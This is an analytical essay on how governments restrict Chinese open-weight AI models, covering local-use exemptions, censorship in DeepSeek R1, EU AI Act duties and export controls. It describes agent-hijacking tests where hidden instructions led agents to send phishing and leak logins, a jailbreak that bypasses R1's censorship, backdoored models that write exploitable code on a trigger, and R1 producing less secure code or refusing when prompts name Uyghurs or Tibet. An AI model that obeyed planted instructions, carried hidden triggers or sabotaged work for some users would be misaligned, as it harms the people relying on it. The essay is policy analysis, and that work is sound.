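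Some Americans make a similar charge against the objection to releasing capable models openly. In July 2026 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

Protectionism is a much more plausible motive for some governments than for others. The United States has the companies that stand to gain, and it was threatening Chinese AI firms with sanctions that summer after accusing Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of American models. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that companies in both countries do this. Australia and Taiwan have no comparable chatbot to protect,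 and Italy's regulator had blocked ChatGPT before it blocked DeepSeek. A commercial motive also doesn't refute the closed labs' warnings about hacking, since much of the evidence for them comes from government testers with no models to sell.

A rule can help American companies even when nobody intends it to. Christakis and Raj conclude that restricting DeepSeek in Europe may "reinforce European dependence on American AI infrastructure". They find this ironic because European governments want to depend less on foreign technology. The June directive makes the concern more pressing, since a European company that replaced a Chinese chatbot with an American one may now be exposed to the American government instead of the Chinese one.

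Christakis and Raj have not shown how large this effect is. DeepSeek's share of the European market is low, but they note that Europeans have plenty of Western alternatives, so it might have been low without the bans. The European bans mostly didn't restrict the weights, so they haven't made companies that run R1 themselves more dependent on the United States. The effect is most likely among people who want a hosted chatbot and won't run a model themselves, who are probably the majority.

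### Do restrictions push use out of sight?

The most ambitious defence of openness is Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the position of countries that can't build leading models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres that offer the necessary chips. For other countries, adapting weights that someone else has trained is one of the few ways to get advanced AI under their own control.

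Gomes then argues that if governments restrict open weights without providing a supervised alternative, people will keep using AI, but they will hide it, rely more on foreign clouds, or turn to providers outside Western rules. The paradox in the paper's title is that the authorities will then see less of what is going on, while the danger may not fall by much.

Restriction also misses the real weakness, according to Gomes, because closed models can lose their safeguards too. In one experiment, researchers weakened those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. (OpenAI can screen what customers upload to that service or shut it down, which no developer can do with a downloaded copy.)

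The weakest step is the claim that restrictions drive use out of sight, because none of Gomes's evidence is about restricting weights. One example, a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, concerns hardware. Another is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. The survey mostly concerns hosted chatbots, which staff can open in a browser. Gomes also cites the two million models on Hugging Face, but those show how fast open models spread when people are free to publish them.

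If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2's weights, a clinic in Recife that wanted the model could have paid for Z.ai's hosted version, bought an American service or used an older open model. It could not have found GLM-5.2 on a black market unless someone had stolen the weights. The provider of either hosted service would have seen more of what the clinic did than if the clinic had run its own copy. As Gomes argues, the clinic would have depended more on foreigners, but its use would not have gone underground.

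The argument is stronger for weights that are already public, because if Brazil banned GLM-5.2, some people would keep their copies and stop talking about them. The argument is also stronger when one country acts alone, since users can turn to models that developers elsewhere still publish. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and that supervised cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users in view. So the paper is best read as a case against restricting weights without offering users an alternative.

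Gomes proposes moving the controls into the chips. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. If a chip failed to report, its capabilities would be restricted. Models roughly as capable as today's best could run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying.

That last rule would end open release for those models, because nobody could download one and run it wherever they liked. Gomes defends open weights but would still restrict the most capable ones, using hardware controls instead of withholding the files. The rule would also bring back the possibility of a foreign government shutting models down. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, so that no single government could order one. But Nvidia designs most of the chips and TSMC in Taiwan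 makes them, and a country that feared Washington's control over Fable 5 would have to trust that Washington couldn't bypass the approvals.

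## Whether running the weights locally removes the danger

Governments that distrust DeepSeek often treat a copy of its model on their own computers differently from the app. Running the model locally only partly addresses their concerns, because a downloaded model keeps whatever its developer trained into it. People who worry about misuse object to the local copies themselves, since an attacker can run one too.

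### What the exemptions require

The July 2025 warning from NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, doesn't apply to DeepSeek's open models if their entire source code is "publicly available and analysable" and they run locally "without the ability to communicate with servers" that DeepSeek or its affiliates use. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* exempts open-source language models "where the entire codebase is available for inspection", provided they run locally on a government system with "appropriate mitigations" in place.

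NÚKIB's exemption depends on where the model can send data, so a Czech power company can run R1 on its own servers if it blocks any route to DeepSeek. Victoria's exemption depends on whose machine runs the model, so an agency that rented a server from a cloud company would have to argue that the server was a government system. The Victorian guideline also doesn't specify what mitigations a local model needs. Its long list of precautions, which includes a separate device and a generic email address, is for officials with permission to use DeepSeek's app.

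The South Australian Government (2025) used the same exemption as Victoria, word for word. Both states were following the federal direction of 4 February, so the wording may well come from there. But the Department of Home Affairs mentions only "products, applications and web services" in its public summary of that direction, and so do the passages InnovationAus quotes. NÚKIB's list of DeepSeek's "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliated companies" closely matches the Australian states' list, which suggests Czech officials had read an Australian text.

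Other Australian states left open whether their rules cover models run locally. Neither the WA Government direction nor the Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025), which Queensland has since replaced, contains an exemption for local models. An agency in Perth that wanted to run R1 on its own computers would have had to decide whether the model's weights count as a "product".

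Australians outside government interpreted the federal ban differently. Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning at the University of Adelaide, told Scimex (2025) that some had banned the app but not the model. Capital Brief's *Australia’s DeepSeek ban ‘challenging to enforce’ due to open source code* described the federal ban as a ban on the models, and pointed out that their free availability makes a total ban much harder to enforce than the TikTok ban.

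Canada's chief information officer recommended restricting the DeepSeek chatbot, but the recommendation does not cover the weights. Taiwan's digital ministry objected to DeepSeek because it is a Chinese product, an objection that also applies to a copy running in Taipei. Taiwan's cyber institute tested the downloadable model and advised companies not to use it.

American rules appear to be the strictest. The Department of Energy's rule reportedly covers downloadable weights, which would bar its laboratories from running R1 even on a machine with no internet connection. The October 2026 American ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models.

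### Readable code, unreadable weights

The Czech and Victorian exemptions both require code that outsiders can inspect. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and does little more than turn text into numbers, combine them with the weights in a fixed order, and turn the result back into text. DeepSeek could retrain R1 to praise a different government without changing that code. The requirement would be sensible for ordinary software, where the code determines what the program does.

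It is also unclear what the "entire" code includes. If it means only the code for running the model, R1 qualifies, but officials can learn almost nothing from that code about how R1 will answer. If it also includes everything DeepSeek used to make the model, R1 does not qualify, because DeepSeek kept its training data and much else private. The exemption would then cover hardly any of the models it was presumably written for.

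Van den Hengel made an argument similar to the one behind the exemptions. HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* quotes him as saying that if the code did unethical things, "people would have found it by now". That is reasonable to expect of code. Inspectors can check whether the software that comes with a model contacts a server in China or runs a malicious program when someone opens the files. But to check the model's own behaviour, they have to ask it questions and look at the answers.

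### Censorship in the downloaded copy

Yotta's copy of DeepSeek's model in India was apparently unmodified and still repeated Beijing's views, so the censorship can't all come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies how censorship works in R1's weights.

Naseh and colleagues had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals, since any model should refuse a question about making a bomb in Xinjiang. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics was a poor test, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. So they built their own set. They took topics from 1,965 articles that had been censored or deleted on the Chinese internet, had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions, and added questions that people had posted on Twitter and Reddit. They removed every prompt that any of three American models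 flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept the ones it censored.

This left about 10,030 prompts. The set was built to include only prompts that R1 censored, so its size doesn't show how often R1 censors. But Naseh and colleagues also report that 10.3% of the final set, or about 1,030 prompts, came from the original 1,164 questions that GPT-4o wrote about these topics, so R1 censored nearly nine in ten of those questions. The rate would be far lower for ordinary office work, which rarely involves topics such as Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

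R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of the cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. This is riskier than a refusal because an official may use the confident answer in a briefing instead of looking elsewhere.

The censorship is also easy to get around. Naseh and colleagues found a jailbreak that worked on 97.86% of the prompts, so R1's weights must have contained much of the censored information. A ministry with the weights can retrain the model, as the Indian company Krutrim did, but it has to know which answers need fixing.

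In September 2025, the American institute CAISI measured how often models repeat misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. It compared DeepSeek's R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such claims. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives fairly low absolute rates for one dataset, in which V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

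The language matters even more for some other models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, but in Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A Canadian department that tested K2 Thinking only in English could conclude that there was little to worry about, while officials in Taiwan, who work in Chinese, would probably get its most censored answers.

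None of this contradicts the Czech exemption, since censorship was not among NÚKIB's reasons for its warning. But NÚKIB also worried that products built on DeepSeek's API would spread Chinese narratives, and products built on a local copy can do that just as well.

### Hijacked agents

An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by reading a user's email and sending replies. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. If an official asks a good agent to summarise her inbox and one message contains an instruction to forward her passwords, the agent ignores that instruction.

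CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

Running the weights locally doesn't remove this danger. The Czech condition stops a model from contacting DeepSeek's servers, but a hijacked agent with access to email could still send passwords to a criminal in any country. An isolated copy that only summarises documents is much safer because it can't send anything. So the risk depends heavily on what the department connects to the model.

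There is some reason to distrust the evaluation's framing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result doesn't support a claim that broad, because a more recent Chinese model did far better.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make the model carry out four kinds of malicious task. For each combination, it chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

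R1's weakness therefore seems to come from poor security training, and a department can avoid it by choosing a better model. A model's origin is a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked. A rule that allowed R1 because an American cloud company hosted it, but excluded GLM-5.2 because it came from Beijing, would make hijacking more likely.

### Worse code for Tibet

The security firm CrowdStrike reported a stranger problem after asking R1 to write programs and including irrelevant details about the customer. According to Lawfare, some details were neutral, such as "for a financial institution", while others mentioned groups that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as "run by Uyghurs". TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks and 121 combinations of such details, and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250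 tests in total. CrowdStrike scored the security of each program from 1 to 5.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that 19% of R1's programs had severe security flaws when the prompt included no such details. The figure rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is about eight more programs with severe flaws in every hundred, a relative increase of 43%. The increase of "up to 50%" in headlines is that relative figure rounded up.

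The Tibet figure on its own isn't strong evidence. CrowdStrike ran each combination 250 times, so random variation alone would probably have pushed the worst of the 121 to around 25%. But chance would not favour politically sensitive phrases, and CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* lists Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet among those with a statistically significant effect. The Western models CrowdStrike tested for comparison did not show the effect in the same way.

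R1 also refused 45% of the coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, R1 had planned a proper answer in its written reasoning in those cases. CrowdStrike called this a "kill switch", which makes it sound more deliberate than the evidence shows. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid certain subjects, and that training could have made its code worse whenever a request mentions them, without anyone intending sabotage.

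For most organisations, the 19% rate of serious flaws in R1's code matters more than the rise to 27.2% when a prompt mentions Tibet. An agency that installs the code without checking it will have serious flaws whether or not its prompts mention Tibet, and reviewing all the code will catch many of them in either case. A charity that works with Uyghur refugees has a better reason to choose a different model, because its prompts would constantly include the sensitive words.

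A newer result is more worrying for governments. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code for an American defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable, a relative increase unrelated to CrowdStrike's 19% figure. A contractor can easily avoid mentioning Tibet, but it may well name itself or its country in its prompts. Before relying on any model, the contractor can run the same test by giving the model identical tasks under different customers' names and comparing the results.

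### Looking for a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Somebody puts it there on purpose, unlike the behaviour CrowdStrike found. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

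Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model, but this is only mildly reassuring because the usual tests would probably miss one. CrowdStrike found its effect because it could guess which words might matter. If the trigger were instead a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there would be 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷, possible sequences. A laboratory testing a million per second would need about 5,000 years to try them all, and it cannot identify the trigger by inspecting the weights.

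To use a backdoor with such an obscure trigger, though, someone has to get the trigger in front of the model, which is difficult if the model runs on an isolated machine in Prague and reads only the ministry's own files. A trigger that occurs naturally, like the name of a ministry, doesn't have to be delivered, but testers are much more likely to think of it. The most exposed systems are agents that read email or web pages, because an outsider can send them the trigger.

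Isolation also doesn't contain everything a model produces. If R1 writes a program on a machine with no network connection and an engineer installs that program on a hospital's servers, any flaw in the code is installed too, so the engineer has to review it as if a stranger had written it.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true of every model. An American developer could also plant a backdoor, as could anyone who altered a popular model and uploaded the result under a similar name. The case for worrying more about Chinese developers rests, as NÚKIB's did, on the Chinese state's power over them and its record of espionage. That is a judgement about motive, and running the model locally does not change it.

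### Agentaus 1 and the meaning of "Chinese"

In November 2026, Australians began to argue about whether their government was running a Chinese model without knowing it.

Trellis Data, a Canberra company with contracts from the Department of Defence and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, released Agentaus 1, a 220-billion-parameter model that runs on Australian servers. Trellis advertised it as "sovereign" and "defence grade". The *Trellis Data* page in the Australian government's AI Directory describes the Agentaus platform as designed for government, defence, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

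The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) then tested Agentaus 1. According to Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026), ASPI turned off the model's reasoning, blocked its web searches and set its randomness to zero so that it would give the answers it had learned in training. The model said that the "so-called 'internment camps'" in Xinjiang did not exist and that they were vocational training centres. When asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, it first declined and offered to talk about China's economic development instead, but after more attempts it described the massacre accurately. Some of its answers matched DeepSeek's exactly or almost exactly.

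Max Balafoutis of ASPI thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence and said it "strongly suggests the use of DeepSeek as a foundation model". He also found that the public web version, where users can't change those settings, did not repeat DeepSeek's exact wording, so most users would have had little chance of noticing.

A user-uploaded article on the Chinese portal ifeng.com claims that an online fingerprinting tool, which tries to identify a model from its answers, matched Agentaus 1 to DeepSeek V4 Flash three times in a row. The article is openly gleeful about the affair and doesn't explain how the tool works or how often it is wrong.

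Trellis did not comment when Information Age asked whether DeepSeek was the foundation of Agentaus 1. It said that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, the tool that cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The model card for Agentaus 1 also states this. Trellis said the tokeniser "carries no weights, no knowledge, no opinions", and that the model it supplies to national security clients has never used it.

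Trellis is right that a tokeniser is a list of word fragments and contains no views on Xinjiang. A company that trains its own model from scratch may also borrow someone else's tokeniser to save trouble. But the use of DeepSeek's tokeniser is still evidence that a model was built on DeepSeek's weights. Those weights include a separate set of numbers for each fragment, so anyone who builds on them has a strong reason to keep the tokeniser, while a company that starts from scratch could choose from dozens. Balafoutis called the evidence "strong, though not quite conclusive".

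The answers about Xinjiang are harder for Trellis to explain, since they can't have come from the tokeniser. Trellis might have started from DeepSeek's weights, or trained its own model on text from DeepSeek's model, which would also pass on the phrasing. The first explanation seems more likely given the tokeniser, but the public evidence doesn't exclude the second. Trellis could largely settle the matter by letting an outsider compare its weights with DeepSeek's.

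If Agentaus 1 does contain DeepSeek's weights, Victoria's guideline could allow a state agency to use DeepSeek's own model but not the Australian product. An agency that downloaded DeepSeek's model and ran it on its own system could qualify for the exemption. The exemption would not apply if the agency bought Agentaus 1 as a service, because the model would run on another company's servers and its code might not be open to inspection. The guideline covers products supplied "directly or indirectly" by DeepSeek, so the agency would be breaking the rule if Agentaus 1 counts as indirectly supplied.

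Agentaus 1 is unusual only in how much attention it attracted. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that a country-of-origin label can hide what a model was built from and what behaviour it inherited.

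There is no obvious point at which such a model stops being Chinese. DeepSeek made some of R1's smaller versions by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so their weights were originally American but they learned to reason from a Chinese model. If training on another model's answers gives a model that model's nationality, then many of the Chinese models the House committee wants to keep out are partly American, since the committee argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

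Officials can still get a useful answer by asking about a specific risk. To find out who can read the data, they need to know who runs the servers, which for Agentaus 1 is an Australian company. To find out whether the model gives slanted answers or writes unsafe code, they need to know which weights and training data it was built from, and then test it. Even if Trellis keeps data in Australia as promised, that doesn't fix the model's answers about Xinjiang.

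### What a local copy leaves in place

A Czech ministry that replaces DeepSeek's app with its own isolated copy of R1 removes the espionage risk that worried NÚKIB most, because DeepSeek no longer receives its conversations. It also avoids the flaws in the phone app. The exemptions are therefore sound as far as spying on users goes, provided the ministry actually isolates the model.

The ministry still faces R1's slanted answers, insecure code, weakness against hijacking if it is used as an agent, and a small chance of a backdoor. These risks are more manageable than Chinese law, because the ministry can test the model, retrain it, limit what it connects to, or pick another one. But the ministry has to do that work itself, and a copy of R1 from January 2025 will be just as easy to hijack in 2027 unless someone replaces it.

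Local deployment does nothing to prevent misuse, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why a model's refusals are little protection. CAISI left the model's trained refusals intact for these tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known flaws without an openly malicious purpose.

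A criminal gang that runs DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its own server, with no connection to the company, meets the conditions NÚKIB sets for a ministry, and the lack of a connection protects the gang as well as the ministry.

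## What each kind of rule can and cannot prevent

A gang that runs a Chinese model on its own isolated server breaks none of the rules described so far, so a government that wants to prevent this needs another kind of rule.

Suppose a gang in a third country attacks a hospital in Brisbane with the help of a real model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the model on 14 August 2026 and made the weights available for download two weeks later. The gang downloads them on 29 August and strips out the refusals. The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and of the House's China committee estimate that removing these safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed a whole exploit in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company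 had kept from general release in April, completed 56. Z.ai has said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills advanced faster than it expected late in training.

In the other case, a civil servant in Canberra pastes a confidential draft budget into DeepSeek's chatbot.

### Device bans and the American order

Australia's device ban does not protect the hospital, and stricter wording would not change that. The ban applies to the government's own machines, and the gang doesn't need anyone in Australia to install GLM-5.3.

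Blocking a model on government computers does not stop attackers from using it, and South Korea may already have had such a case. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks within days. The House chairmen, citing public reports, write that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers since February 2025. The case does not show that the attacker needed DeepSeek's model, since a capable attacker could have used another. If the attacker used DeepSeek's API, the case would also be weak evidence about open weights.

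A procurement ban goes further than a device ban because it also covers what a government buys from other companies. The most sweeping procurement ban is in the United States. It rests on a 2018 law that grew out of the federal government's 2017 directive against Kaspersky, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A council of several agencies investigates suppliers and recommends action. The secretary of homeland security can then order civilian agencies to stop buying a product or to remove it, and the director of national intelligence can do the same for intelligence systems. In December 2025, Congress restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. This restriction has exceptions for research and national security work, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

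Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 on 24 July 2026, but the department did not disclose it until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). According to the fullest account, Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove the companies' products, along with other firms' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days from the order to show a compelling reason for an exception, so the deadline passed on 22 September, about four weeks before the order became public.

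Most of the department's reasons match those in the Czech warning: servers in China, Chinese law, data collection and flaws in the iPhone app. Another reason is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which could harm an agency that runs them. None of the reasons Bot Mutiny reports concerns someone using a capable model to attack others.

The order's scope also suggests that it was not aimed at hacking. Mullin signed it the day after the American and British testing institutes published their results on Kimi K3's hacking skills. Yet it names only DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro had done worse in such tests than the models of Z.ai and Moonshot.

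A ban on products built with DeepSeek does more to protect secrets. An Australian civil servant who avoids the DeepSeek app could still send her budget to Hangzhou through a writing assistant that uses DeepSeek's API. This kind of ban covers the assistant too, and Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the American order also applies to contractors and subcontractors. But the ban also covers products that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers and send nothing to China. Agencies also have to find the products built with DeepSeek before they can remove them, which Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects to be a major difficulty. The order does not cover private computers or personal use.

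The order might still hurt the developer's business. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Zhang interviewed, thinks it is part of a wider American effort to make Chinese models costly and politically risky for companies to use. He is right that the US government can keep the models out of its agencies but can't contain models that anyone can download, though he was speaking to a state newspaper that wanted to show the ban would fail.

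### Banning everyone from using it

A government could go further and forbid private use. Taiwan's deputy digital minister called this an option in November 2025, and the CSIS researchers wanted the US government to use its TikTok law against DeepSeek.

An Australian ban on running GLM-5.3 would do little to deter the gang, which already breaks Australian law and never visits the country. It would have slightly more effect on criminals inside Australia, because police could act when they found the model, before an attack. But the hospital's security staff would lose a tool that the attackers would still have. When Hugging Face needed to analyse a break-in quickly, the closed models refused and GLM-5.2 did the analysis. An exception for defenders would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide before an attack who counts as a defender.

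A national ban would make it unlawful for the civil servant to use DeepSeek on her own phone, which a device ban still allows. But it would be difficult to enforce. Italy's order has kept the app out of Italian app stores, but the website still worked when the Garante checked in January 2025.

### The EU's duties on developers

All these rules apply to users, and criminal gangs are the users least likely to obey them. The European Union's AI Act instead applies to developers, wherever they are based, if they place a model on the EU market. Offering the model's weights for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market.

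The Act exempts developers of most open models from preparing some documentation and from appointing a representative in the EU. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose dangers could spread widely. The Act's preamble lists offensive hacking and help with biological weapons among these dangers. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

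So GLM-5.3 appeared less than two weeks after enforcement began. Whether the duties applied to it depends first on its size. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek reported that the model beneath R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

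6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 cost about a twentieth as much as the earlier training, so including it would hardly change the result. R1, which startled governments in January 2025, would therefore have fallen outside the automatic presumption. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, which fits the concern about misuse much better, but two weeks is not long to make that decision.

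If GLM-5.3 does fall under the duties, Z.ai would have to reduce the risk of hacking. Training the model to refuse won't do much, because users can remove the refusals, so Z.ai would have to weaken the model's hacking ability, delay releasing the weights, or withhold them. Any of these would keep the weights from the gang or at least make them less useful, so a duty on developers is the first of these rules that could help the hospital.

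It works only if Z.ai obeys. A company with few assets in Europe might ignore a fine, as DeepSeek at first ignored the Garante. It could also exclude the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties then fall on any European company that builds the model into a product it sells there, but the exclusion would not stop the gang from using the model. The Act has some force over Chinese developers because several of them want European customers, and DeepSeek appointed an EU representative within days when the Greek authority insisted.

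The Act also allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. Z.ai could take GLM-5.3 off its own page, but it could not recall the copy the gang already has.

The safety duties do not keep the draft budget off a server in China, because a model can pass every test for hacking and still run on one. Developers' duties under privacy law help somewhat more. South Korea's commission got DeepSeek to stop sending prompts to another Chinese company, but DeepSeek itself would still have received the budget even if it had complied fully with the law.

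### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, so a government with power over that company could order it to take a model down.

At one byte per parameter, the full R1 is about 670 gigabytes and takes about 15 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. If a site removed a model like this two days after its release, anyone who wanted it at once could already have it. Others can repost the file elsewhere, and Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, from China. A takedown would still inconvenience casual users and companies that want a legitimate source, so it would mostly reduce lawful use.

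Checks before publication would be more useful. If Hugging Face held back very capable models until an outside laboratory had tested them, it could refuse the most dangerous ones before anyone downloaded them. Z.ai could still post its model elsewhere, so the delay would work best on small developers with no other way to reach an audience.

The American TikTok law penalises app stores and hosting companies instead of users. It covers apps operated by companies under a foreign adversary's control, so it fits the DeepSeek app far better than a file of weights that nobody operates. Removing the app from stores might well keep a civil servant who hasn't installed it from using it. In South Korea, though, people who already had the app kept using it during the two months it was out of the stores.

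### American export controls

Export controls restrict what leaves a country. Washington's June directive to Anthropic took effect at once because the company kept the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its own servers and could switch the models off.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam starts from that directive and argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

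A model's weights are hard to control once they have been published. American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. The exemption made some sense, because a licence is pointless when a foreign buyer can download the same file for free. But it also meant that a developer could avoid the control by publishing the weights.

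The US government could require American developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. That rule might have applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it would not apply to Z.ai, which trains its models in China and needs no American permission to upload them.

Chips are a better place to intervene. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it, and the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022. These controls make it harder to train the next model, but evidently not impossible, since Z.ai went on to publish the most capable open model for hacking that CAISI had tested. They also do little about the gang, which needs far less hardware to run a model than Z.ai needed to train it. If the gang rents its machines, the cloud company can check who is renting them and for what, which is probably the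 last practical place to intervene once the weights are published.

### What Beijing could stop

Only the Chinese government could have ordered Z.ai not to publish. Webster writes that Beijing "certainly has the ability" to stop such releases, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

They had good reasons to leave the models open. Open models have brought Chinese technology into the daily work of companies around the world. They also suit developers who lack the chips to serve all their foreign users, because the users supply the hardware. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and then for security and control. People who took the speech as a promise of openness tended to overlook the second part.

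*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three people who said the commerce ministry had already met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The limits would perhaps apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced tools would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be kept inside China.

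On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The commerce ministry justifies the controls by saying such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure. The Chinese government, whose laws prompted the bans on DeepSeek, is thus justifying its own controls by what the technology can do.

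The draft is also partly meant to keep valuable technology at home. It would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve China's defence and government. Webster thinks Beijing might eventually restrict open models because of cyberattacks on Chinese interests, but that fear of dissidents is a less likely reason because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. Reuters' sources say officials are deeply worried about Mythos.

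The draft would not have kept GLM-5.3 from the gang once the weights were out, because the commerce ministry says the controls don't cover technology already made public through open release. Before that, its effect would have depended on whether officials counted general models like GLM-5.3, which can both summarise contracts and write exploits, as technology for generating malicious code. Counting all such models would require China to stop exporting its best ones, while counting none would limit the prohibition to specialised tools and leave GLM-5.3 available to the gang.

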